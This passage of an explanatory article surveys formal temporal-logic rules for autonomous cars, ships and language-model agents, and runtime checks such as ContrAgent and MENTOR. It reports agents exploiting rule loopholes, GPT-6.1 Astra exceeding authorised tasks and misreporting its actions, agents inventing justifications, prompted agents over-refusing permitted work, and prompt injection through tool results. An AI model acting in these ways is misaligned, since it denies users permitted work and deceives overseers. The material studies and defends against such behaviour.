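LTL has no operator for "within the last three seconds", so Maierhofer and colleagues use metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the temporal operators.

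Suppose the car and another vehicle are both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the other vehicle cuts in 8 metres ahead. If the car slows steadily to 28 m/s over the next three seconds, the gap grows to 11 metres. The required distance falls to 4.7 metres, because the vehicle ahead is now faster and would take longer to stop. The car complies easily, although most passengers would probably not consider a gap of 4.7 metres safe at 100 km/h.

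Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly in drone recordings of German motorways. Only 63% of the drivers kept a safe distance, even by this lenient measure, so an agent that learned its norms by imitating them would learn to tailgate. While 78% kept to the speed limit, about 37% obeyed every rule tested, even though the recordings cover only several seconds of each journey.

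### Stopping, endangering and yellow lights

Intersections need more definitions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use these, among others:

| Legal term | Measurable test |
|---|---|
| Stopping at a stop sign | Moving at no more than 0.1 m/s for three seconds, within a metre of the line |
| Endangering another vehicle | Being in the area where the two paths conflict less than 1 second before the other vehicle enters it, entering less than 0.5 seconds after it leaves, or making a vehicle within 15 metres brake at 1 m/s² or more |
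| Being able to stop for a yellow light | Being able to halt before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s² |

In recordings from two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. That rate is low, given that most vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Many drivers who did pass one rolled through slowly or stopped on or just after the line.

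A formula can easily fail to capture the rule it is meant to express, as the yellow-light rule shows. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop. If the light turns yellow when the car is 30 metres away, the driver should stop. But the published formula forbids crossing on yellow only if such a stop has remained possible at every moment since the light changed. A driver who carries on is within 24 metres of the intersection less than half a second later. Stopping is then no longer possible by the formula's standard, so the formula no longer forbids crossing.

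The designer could fix this by recording whether the car was able to stop when the light changed. In a program that evaluates human drivers, the mistake only hides some violations, but a learning agent rewarded for arriving sooner could exploit it, much as Alcaraz's taxi waited for evening so that it was allowed to speed.

The intersection rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assume the car has a clear view. Maierhofer and colleagues plan to add pedestrians and cyclists.

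### From a maritime law to permitted actions

At sea, the relevant law is the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). If two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side, called the give-way vessel, must keep out of the way. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed. The UK Supreme Court described these crossing rules as "of cardinal importance to the safety of navigation" in a case about whether they applied to two ships near the entrance to a narrow channel. Krasowski and Althoff avoid such disputes by considering only the open sea.

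With their parameters, the give-way vessel's duty becomes

$$\Box\big(\textit{crossing begins} \rightarrow (\Diamond_{[0,130]}\,\textit{turn right} \wedge \Diamond_{[60,200]}\,\neg\textit{collision course})\big)$$

The subscripts are times in seconds, so the ship must make its turn within 130 seconds and must be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins. The propositions have these definitions:

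- **Collision course.** If both ships held their present course and speed, they would pass too close to each other within 420 seconds. "Too close" means less than about two lengths of the other ship.
- **Crossing begins.** The ships are not in a crossing encounter now, but they will be from the next ten-second step until at least 60 seconds from now if neither changes course or speed. In a crossing encounter, they are on a collision course, and the other ship is between 5° and 112.5° to the right of the bow and heading left.
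- **Turn right.** The ship has changed its course by at least 20° to the right since the encounter began. The turn has to be this large so that the other crew can recognise it.

The COLREGS also require the give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead of the other vessel if circumstances allow. The formula has no separate condition for this, although a right turn will usually take the give-way vessel behind the other one.

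Suppose two ships are heading for the same point at right angles, each at 5 m/s. They count as being on a collision course once each is 420 seconds, or 2,100 metres, from that point. If the other ship is on the right, the agent's ship must give way. The 200-second deadline leaves a wide margin, because after 200 seconds on its old course the agent's ship would still be 1,100 metres from that point.

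The agent normally chooses from combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates. When it has to give way, a program limits this choice as follows:

1. It keeps only right turns that change the course by at least 20° in 40 seconds. Turning at 0.012 radians per second, for example, changes it by 27.5°.
2. It simulates each turn for 40 seconds while the other ship keeps its course and speed. It accepts the manoeuvre if the ships never overlap, with a safety margin around the other ship, and are no longer on a collision course at the end.
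3. If the manoeuvre fails, the program adds another 40 seconds, in which the ship either keeps turning or goes straight at the same or a higher speed. It repeats this until a manoeuvre passes or the total reaches 200 seconds.
4. The agent can choose any turn that begins an accepted manoeuvre. After each 40 seconds, if the encounter is not yet over, it can choose only among the accepted continuations.

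When the agent's ship is the stand-on vessel, the only permitted action is to keep its course and speed. When no encounter is under way, the agent can choose any regular action.

Keeping course and speed becomes dangerous if the other ship fails to give way. Krasowski and Althoff therefore add an emergency rule that overrides all the others. The program calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes if it never exceeds 10 m/s or accelerates at more than 0.045 m/s² in any direction. This prediction is cautious because it includes positions up to 729 metres to one side of the ship's present course. If any of these positions overlaps the path of the agent's ship, a fixed controller takes over. Depending on the situation, it steers behind the other ship, turns 90° or accelerates away.

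### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove two theorems. The first is about a statechart, a diagram of the ship's modes and the conditions for switching between them. It shows that the statechart follows the formalised rules and their priorities. The second shows that an agent limited to the permitted actions in each mode complies with the rules. Both depend on five assumptions:

- The ships are on the open sea, with no traffic signs, separation zones or fixed obstacles.
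- There is exactly one other vessel, and both are power-driven.
- The agent's ship moves exactly as its model predicts.
- The agent's ship knows the other vessel's current state without measurement error.
- No collision-avoidance rule applies at the start.

The second assumption avoids a gap in the COLREGS. When three ships meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and change it for the third, and the rules provide no way to resolve this conflict.

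The proof also depends on how the other ship behaves during a regular manoeuvre. The program accepts a right turn because the turn would end the collision course if the other ship kept its course and speed, as the law requires of it in a crossing. If the other ship turns, the two may still be on a collision course after 200 seconds, and the agent's ship must then rely on the emergency controller.

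Krasowski and Althoff don't prove that their emergency controller works, because the COLREGS don't define how a ship should minimise the risk of a collision, which leaves no specification to verify the controller against. Their formula requires an "emergency manoeuvre", which they define as whatever the controller does. They prove rule compliance, but have only experimental evidence that ships avoid collisions.

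The second theorem also does not show that a permitted action always exists, only that every permitted action complies. The search in step 3 can reach 200 seconds without finding an acceptable manoeuvre. A shield as defined by Alshiekh and colleagues would prevent this by keeping the agent away from states with no safe action. Krasowski and Althoff instead tune the rules' parameters by hand so that the ship detects encounters early enough, and leave to future work a proof that the rules can always be satisfied.

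### Results at sea

Critical encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them, using 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. They used PPO to train three kinds of agents, ten of each. The baseline agents received a penalty for collisions but no other information about the rules. The "rule-reward" agents also lost points for being near another ship and closing in on it. The "safe" agents had the same reward as the rule-reward agents but could choose only permitted actions.

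The researchers also extracted 49 critical encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast and replaced one of the ships with the agent. In both tests, they also added the filter to the baseline and rule-reward agents after training.

| Encounters | Agent | Filter | Reached goal | Mean length of run | Runs with a collision | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Baseline | None | 86.8% | 566 s | 3.13% | 2.65 |
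| Constructed | Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 544 s | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Constructed | Baseline | Added after training | 44.0% | 678 s | 0% | 0 |
| Constructed | Rule-reward | Added after training | 47.6% | 702 s | 0% | 0 |
| Constructed | Safe | From the start | 86.3% | 647 s | 0% | 0 |
| Recorded | Baseline | None | 83.1% | 563 s | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Recorded | Rule-reward | None | 84.7% | 550 s | 0.41% | 0.82 |
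| Recorded | Baseline | Added after training | 78.3% | 591 s | 0% | 0 |
| Recorded | Rule-reward | Added after training | 82.4% | 565 s | 0% | 0 |
| Recorded | Safe | From the start | 78.2% | 630 s | 0% | 0 |

In the constructed encounters, the ten baseline agents had about 190 collisions in 6,000 runs and the safe agents had none. The safe agents also had no collisions or violations during training, while the other agents collided in about 5% of runs throughout. The recorded encounters are much weaker evidence, because a collision rate of 0.41% over 490 runs is two collisions, so having none could be luck.

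The violation counts are inflated because a stand-on ship that drifts off course adds one violation for every ten-second step. Even so, the rule-reward agents violated the rules almost as often as the baseline agents, and slightly more often in recorded traffic. Their extra reward depends on the other ship's distance, direction and approach speed, not on whether the agent breaks a formalised rule. Penalising each violation, as a normative restraining bolt does, might have worked better.

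In the constructed encounters, obeying the law made the safe agents take 19% longer than the unfiltered rule-reward agents and reach the goal 4 percentage points less often. When the filter was added only after training, the success rate fell by more than 40 percentage points, probably because the filter led the agents into situations they had rarely or never seen. In recorded traffic it fell by only about 2 to 5 points, because those encounters were easier and the filter had less to correct. Adding the filter after training also caused a larger loss for Pac-Man in the small maze.

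All of these tests were run in simulation, and the other ship followed a fixed path without reacting to the agent. In the constructed encounters, this path was nearly straight. The tests therefore include many ships that fail to give way, but they give little evidence of how the agent would respond to a ship that suddenly turns the wrong way. Krasowski and Althoff propose trying the agent on a real-world test bed next.

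### When a driver has to break a rule

Suppose a lorry has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. A car that never crosses the line will wait until somebody tows the lorry away. Most people would cross the line once the oncoming lane was clear.

A designer who can foresee a situation that calls for an exception can write the exception into the rule itself. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) divides each LTL rule into a premise and a conclusion and puts the exceptions in the premise. The three-second allowance after a cut-in has the same structure. A rule for the lorry might forbid crossing the line "unless an obstacle blocks the lane and the other lane is clear".

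Some laws allow exceptions without listing them. The German rule on following distance says that the gap must "generally" be large enough, which allows exceptions such as traffic moving off after a wait. A paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles this word with two versions of the rule, one to identify drivers who have certainly complied and one to identify drivers who have certainly violated it. In the second version, a short gap counts as a violation only if neither vehicle is part of a convoy and the car is going faster than 10 m/s.

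A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s may therefore fit neither category. An inspector can leave such cases to a court, but a filter on a learning agent must act at once, so its designer has to choose whether to allow or forbid them.

The same volume includes an encoding of Queensland's overtaking rule by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues. They use defeasible deontic logic, as the Pac-Man supervisor does, so exceptions can be separate rules. Australians drive on the left and normally overtake on the right. For illustration, suppose a driver may overtake on the left only if the vehicle ahead is waiting to turn right:

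$$r_0: \ \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{overtake left}$$

$$r_1: \ \textit{waiting to turn right} \leadsto_O \textit{overtake left}$$

The rules shown here have no clock, so a labelling function would have to measure anything like the three seconds after a cut-in.

### Ranking the rules of the road

No designer can list every exception, and rules can conflict in ways nobody foresaw. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) therefore ranks the rules. In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, such as by the number of seconds a car spends over the centre line. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule.

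Unlike a true-or-false formula, a measure can distinguish between degrees of violation, so if the car has to cross the line, four seconds over it is better than ten. The designer can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other. If comfort and punctuality are not ranked, neither a smooth but late journey nor a rough but punctual one counts as better. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its constraints, so that a designer can add local rules without weakening the existing ones.

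The broken-down lorry shows that a ranking still needs carefully chosen rules. Suppose avoiding collisions comes first and the car has two options:

| Option | Collision | Seconds over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a tow truck | None | 0 | 3,600 |
| Pass when the road is clear | None | 6 | 20 |

If the rule against crossing a solid line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits for an hour behind a lorry blocking its lane. If avoiding delay ranks higher, the car passes the lorry, but it also crosses a solid line to save one second behind a slow tractor. It is better to rank "do not stay blocked for more than two minutes" above the line rule and "avoid delay" below it. The car then waits briefly before passing the lorry, and it stays behind the tractor.

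Krasowski and Althoff's ship uses a small rulebook in which the emergency rule has the highest priority, the give-way rules share second place, and the stand-on rule comes last.

A rulebook can also shape a learning agent's reward. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) train agents to choose trajectories, which are easier to interpret than individual steering commands. The reward depends on a structured rulebook and changes with the situation, so the agent can learn when an exception applies. In the lorry example, such a reward could penalise crossing the line on an open road but not when the lorry blocks the lane.

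Bogdoll and colleagues report that agents with a learned model of their environment completed complex scenarios at high rates. This is good evidence that the agents learned to use exceptions where they needed them. But an agent that crossed the line too readily could also complete those scenarios, so a test of compliance would have to count unnecessary violations too. Unlike the ship's filter, this kind of reward doesn't guarantee compliance.

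### From simulation to the road

Rulebooks have come closest to everyday use of any of this work. Censi and colleagues report using them on the self-driving cars developed at nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv. But a rulebook specifies how a car should behave, and its use on the road doesn't show that a learned policy can obey it there. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on recordings of real drivers and planned to try the intersection rules in their own automated test vehicle.

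Because the formulas don't depend on any particular driving program, later systems can reuse them. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a large language model's driving decisions against German traffic rules, including the safe-distance rule that Maierhofer and colleagues had formalised for motorways. Conversion tools can rewrite such rules from metric temporal logic into LTLf. *SanDRA* applies the rules in a separate verification step rather than relying on the model's prompt, because the model might misinterpret rules given in a prompt and its reasoning about them would remain implicit.

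## Formal norms for language-model agents

Ships and cars have few possible actions, and a program can measure most of what their rules refer to. Language-model agents can act in far more ways. Each is a large language model connected to tools, such as a booking system, an email account or a program that runs code. It acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example the route and class of a flight.

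Companies use these agents for long tasks with little supervision, and the agents sometimes do more than anyone authorised. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests failed to disclose accurately what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

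Pac-Man's designers could specify the act they wanted to forbid and detect it on a grid, but "going beyond the task" is much harder to define. Several research groups have nevertheless written formal rules for language-model agents, which they enforce when an agent calls a tool.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has three parts: a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. One rule for a household robot applies whenever the robot is about to pour a liquid. If the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, the program stops the robot. Other responses are to ask the user, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider. AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so the designer has to program any dependence on earlier events into the conditions.

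*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses LTLf instead. Its program, ContrAgent, turns each rule into an automaton and advances it before a tool runs. A refund rule might require approval before any refund and cap the amount at $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the recorded run and returns the reason to the agent.

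The closest relative of the water-tank shield is MENTOR, which Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built for company manuals. In their example, an employee asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, bans flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. The first rule becomes

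$$\neg\textit{book}\ W\ \textit{check distance}$$

where $W$ is "weak until". Unlike the ordinary "until", it is also true if the distance check never happens, as long as no booking does either. A further formula, $\Diamond\,\textit{booked}$, requires a successful booking before the agent finishes. The run then goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train and then a flight. MENTOR blocks both calls and suggests checking the distance.
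2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so it may book a flight.
3. The agent tries to book business class. The employee gave no urgent reason, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests economy.
4. The agent books an economy seat, which fulfils the duty to book, and may now finish.

LTL handles the order of the calls, while a separate solver checks their arguments, which can take an unlimited number of values. MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing before step 4, which enforces an achievement obligation. But if every flight is full, the agent can't fulfil this obligation, and MENTOR keeps blocking it from finishing until it has made a preset number of calls.

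MENTOR can return its verdict as text, or it can intervene while the model is writing a tool call. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. MENTOR can set the probability to zero for tokens that could only lead to a forbidden tool, and raise it for tokens that lead to a useful one. This second method requires access to the model's probabilities.

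### Violations prevented and tasks lost

Wang and colleagues tested a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and breakage. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks of a given kind. With rules, it completed no hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the result shows how well rules can work against hazards known in advance.

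The results were more mixed for an agent that writes code. Given risky instructions, it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, but the researchers inspected these and judged 58 harmless, so about one warning in six was a false alarm.

ContrAgent's main test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Each domain has a written procedure that permits some requests and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

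| How the agent received the rules | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | – |
| In its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Through a second model that judged each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Through ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

An agent with the rules in its prompt often refused requests that the rules allowed, and long procedures made this worse. Its success rate on permitted tasks fell from 87% with one or two constraints to 18% with ten or more, while ContrAgent's stayed at 77% or above.

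Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's open-source software, so an independent test would be useful. The paper's appendix also reports a weaker result. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same rules caught only 75% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the rules caught 55%, although they had blocked nearly everything in the live test. One possible reason is that the live agent had never seen the procedure, so its violations were more obvious. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to missing rules, since correcting the most influential label raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

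Anand and colleagues use a stricter measure, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task five times in a row. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 62% to 77% on business operations and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 14 points in its best domain and by 3 in its worst. These scores look low partly because all five runs must succeed. If runs fail independently, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time scores $0.95^5$, or 77%. The measure also doesn't separate broken rules from unfinished tasks, so it shows that the shield's benefits outweighed the tasks it prevented, but not how many it prevented.

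Suggesting a next step seems to help. On the business tasks, the open model Gemma 4 scored 51% without a shield, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR, though with standard errors of 7 points, neither gap is conclusive alone. Anand and colleagues found that agents under methods other than MENTOR often kept repeating a blocked call.

### Rules that only have weight

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to extract LTL rules from policy documents. They found that treating every extracted rule as absolute can cause many false alarms, because some rules are inaccurate or unimportant. Each rule therefore has a learned weight. The program compares the agent's proposed action with not acting, and makes each option more probable the greater the total weight of the rules it satisfies. It allows the action if

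$$P(\text{act}) - P(\text{don't act}) \ge \epsilon$$

where the user sets $\epsilon$. For example, suppose deleting a file breaks one rule of weight 1 and affects no others. The two probabilities are then $1/(1+e) = 0.27$ and 0.73, and the difference is −0.46. The program blocks the deletion if $\epsilon$ is 0 but allows it if $\epsilon$ is −0.5. A formula in temporal logic is therefore no guarantee that the program will treat the rule as binding.

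On recorded runs from six web environments, ShieldAgent raised a false alarm in 4.8% of safe cases and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. In live use, the share of successful tasks in which the agent also complied with policy rose only from 45% to 64%, averaged over the six environments, so more than a third of the successes still involved a violation. This measure counts only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how many tasks failed because of the checks. ShieldAgent took about half a minute to check each recorded case.

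### Why enforce rules from outside the model

An external check doesn't depend on how the agent learned its policy. When Xiao and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weaker model, the agent with rules in its prompt went from blocking 94% of forbidden tasks to 45%. ContrAgent, which uses an external check, still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, because the check can stop bad calls but doesn't make the agent more capable.

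This independence matters most to organisations that buy their models. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, consider defence staff work, where the obligations are already written and binding. The vendor supplies the models as finished components and updates them on its own schedule, so the buyer can't retrain them.

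Explicit rules also make an audit possible. A ContrAgent report identifies the broken rule and the call that broke it, and replaying the same run always gives the same verdict. When Xiao and colleagues replayed customer-service runs by Claude 3.7, they found it had broken at least one rule in nearly every run that passed the benchmark. In 97–99% of these runs, it had written to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids. Few customers would mind this, so someone still has to decide which violations matter, as with the normative supervisor's count of broken rules.

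The evidence comes mostly from small or older models. The live tests used models such as Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, all much less capable than OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A deterministic check returns the same result for the same call from any model, but a more capable agent may reach a forbidden outcome through calls that no rule mentions.

### What counts as a forbidden action

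The Pac-Man supervisor needed constitutive norms to link at most five moves to "eat a ghost". No designer can write such norms for every program that a language-model agent might run.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that automatically written rules can be clear enough for a program to apply and still cover more or fewer cases than intended. They gave OpenAI's o1 model a description of the agent, three sample rules and some examples of risks. The model turned "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine. Its rule for the coding agent protected the configuration files named in the examples but not similar files elsewhere.

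The generated rules failed to stop 13% of the risky programs and did not prevent violations in three of eight driving scenarios. One law required the car to drive slowly in fog or rain, but the generated rule limited its speed only in the fast lane.

The published figures for the household robot are ambiguous. According to the results section, the rules stopped 95.56% of risky tasks. The abstract instead gives 95.56% as the rules' precision, the share of blocked tasks that really were risky, and gives 70.96% as the share of risks they caught.

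These rules are also simpler than temporal formulas, which can also get the order of events wrong. MENTOR tries to catch such mistakes with several language-model agents. One translates the manual into formulas. Another writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program then finds the runs on which the formulas and labels disagree, and the agents revise one or the other. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this and found that compliance dropped with weaker translators. They point out that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct, since both agents may have misread the manual in the same way. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect the rules before use and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

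The difficulty depends heavily on the rule, as research on robots shows. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) translates constraints such as "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book" into LTL. The terms are concrete, so a program can easily tell whether the robot has complied. However, the method joins all the constraints with "and", so one breach makes the whole formula false, as in the water tank example. ContrAgent avoids this by checking each contract separately.

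*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) starts from broad rules such as "do not harm humans". A language model translates these rules into LTL formulas specific to the robot's current surroundings, and a program checks the robot's plan against the formulas. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that this reduced unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. However, the check enforces only the language model's interpretation of harm in those surroundings.

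Temporal logic also can't express some concepts. Suppose a file must stay in one country. The file is in a folder on a server in a building, and any of these can move. Kekatos and colleagues show that even first-order temporal logic can't in general capture such chains of containment, so they check location separately. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a rule language that can follow chains of any length, including those that pass through several agents. According to Xiao and colleagues, however, rules in this language can require that something happened earlier but not that the agent do something later.

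### Who can write to the record

A rule that depends on past events can be enforced reliably only if the record of those events is accurate. Faulty sensors gave the reward machines wrong labels by accident, but someone may have a reason to falsify a language-model agent's labels. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that finer-grained policies depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. It therefore treats knowing the source of each piece of information as a precondition for enforcing those policies.

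The agent can also supply false information. Anand and colleagues observed agents inventing an urgent reason to book business class. In MENTOR, a separate language model reads the employee's request before the first call and records whether it gives an urgent reason, so the agent can't change that record with a later claim. The separate model can still misread the request, and Anand and colleagues found that small open models struggled with this task until they were trained further.

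Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded runs in which emails, web pages or other tool results contained hidden instructions from an attacker. ContrAgent blocked a tool call if the call's target, such as an email address, had first appeared in a tool result and wasn't on a list of legitimate targets for the task. Across 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. But the list came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company wouldn't have these for its own tasks, so it would have to decide which targets are legitimate.

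In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks affected only the agent's reply. MENTOR also can't check what an agent tells the user. Of the two problems reported with GPT-6.1 Astra, these tools could therefore address unauthorised actions more directly than inaccurate accounts of the model's work.

### Whether anyone can prove an agent safe

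In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stricter standard than blocking bad calls. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their system's safety. Society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail.

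Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model.

The specification determines how much a developer must know to prove that an agent meets it. To prove that an agent never issues a refund without approval, a developer needs to know little more than that every refund goes through one tool and that the record of approvals is correct. Proving that the agent never harms a customer requires a model of what customers do with its advice. Even the proof for the container ship depended on strong assumptions about the sea and the other vessel.

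A world model can be cautious instead of exact. The water tank's shield uses a coarse model of this kind, which works because water can flow only so fast. There is no such limit on how a reader might respond to an email. If the model includes every possible response, the verifier can't prove any email harmless, so the agent can't send any.

Another difficulty, noted in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), is that standard temporal logics assume a system either satisfies a property or doesn't, whereas the safety of language-model agents is a matter of probability. A developer could instead prove that the probability of harm is below some limit, as the drone's designers did with PCTL. But the probabilities would have to come from the world model, which would still need to be accurate.

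Dalrymple and colleagues maintain that research could plausibly produce such guarantees at a feasible cost while keeping systems competitive. For software containing a language model, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, calls static verification of the whole system currently impractical. It recommends run-time checks as a complement to proof. The case for guarantees is therefore strongest for specifications about the tools themselves and weakest for broad harms, which are the reason many people want guarantees.

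### Norms in ordinary language

Developers also train language models on norms written in ordinary language. A model trained this way may recognise that heating a kettle of wine is dangerous even if no norm mentions wine. It can also apply norms to its replies to the user, which a check on tool calls can't do. But training doesn't guarantee compliance, and a later version may comply less well than an earlier one, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

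The SOPBench results offer a partial comparison, since the prompted agent had to interpret its rules itself. The agent tended to refuse too much, while a formal check tends to allow whatever its rules don't mention. This is a reason to use both, with formal rules for acts visible in a tool call and trained judgement for the rest.

Xiao and colleagues suggest a closer combination, in which developers compile the contracts into reward machines and use them to train the model further. The agent could then learn to make plans that comply with a rule instead of attempting calls that violate it. But because it would learn from a reward, it might accept the penalty for a violation when breaking the rule earns more reward overall, so the developer would still need to check its calls after training.
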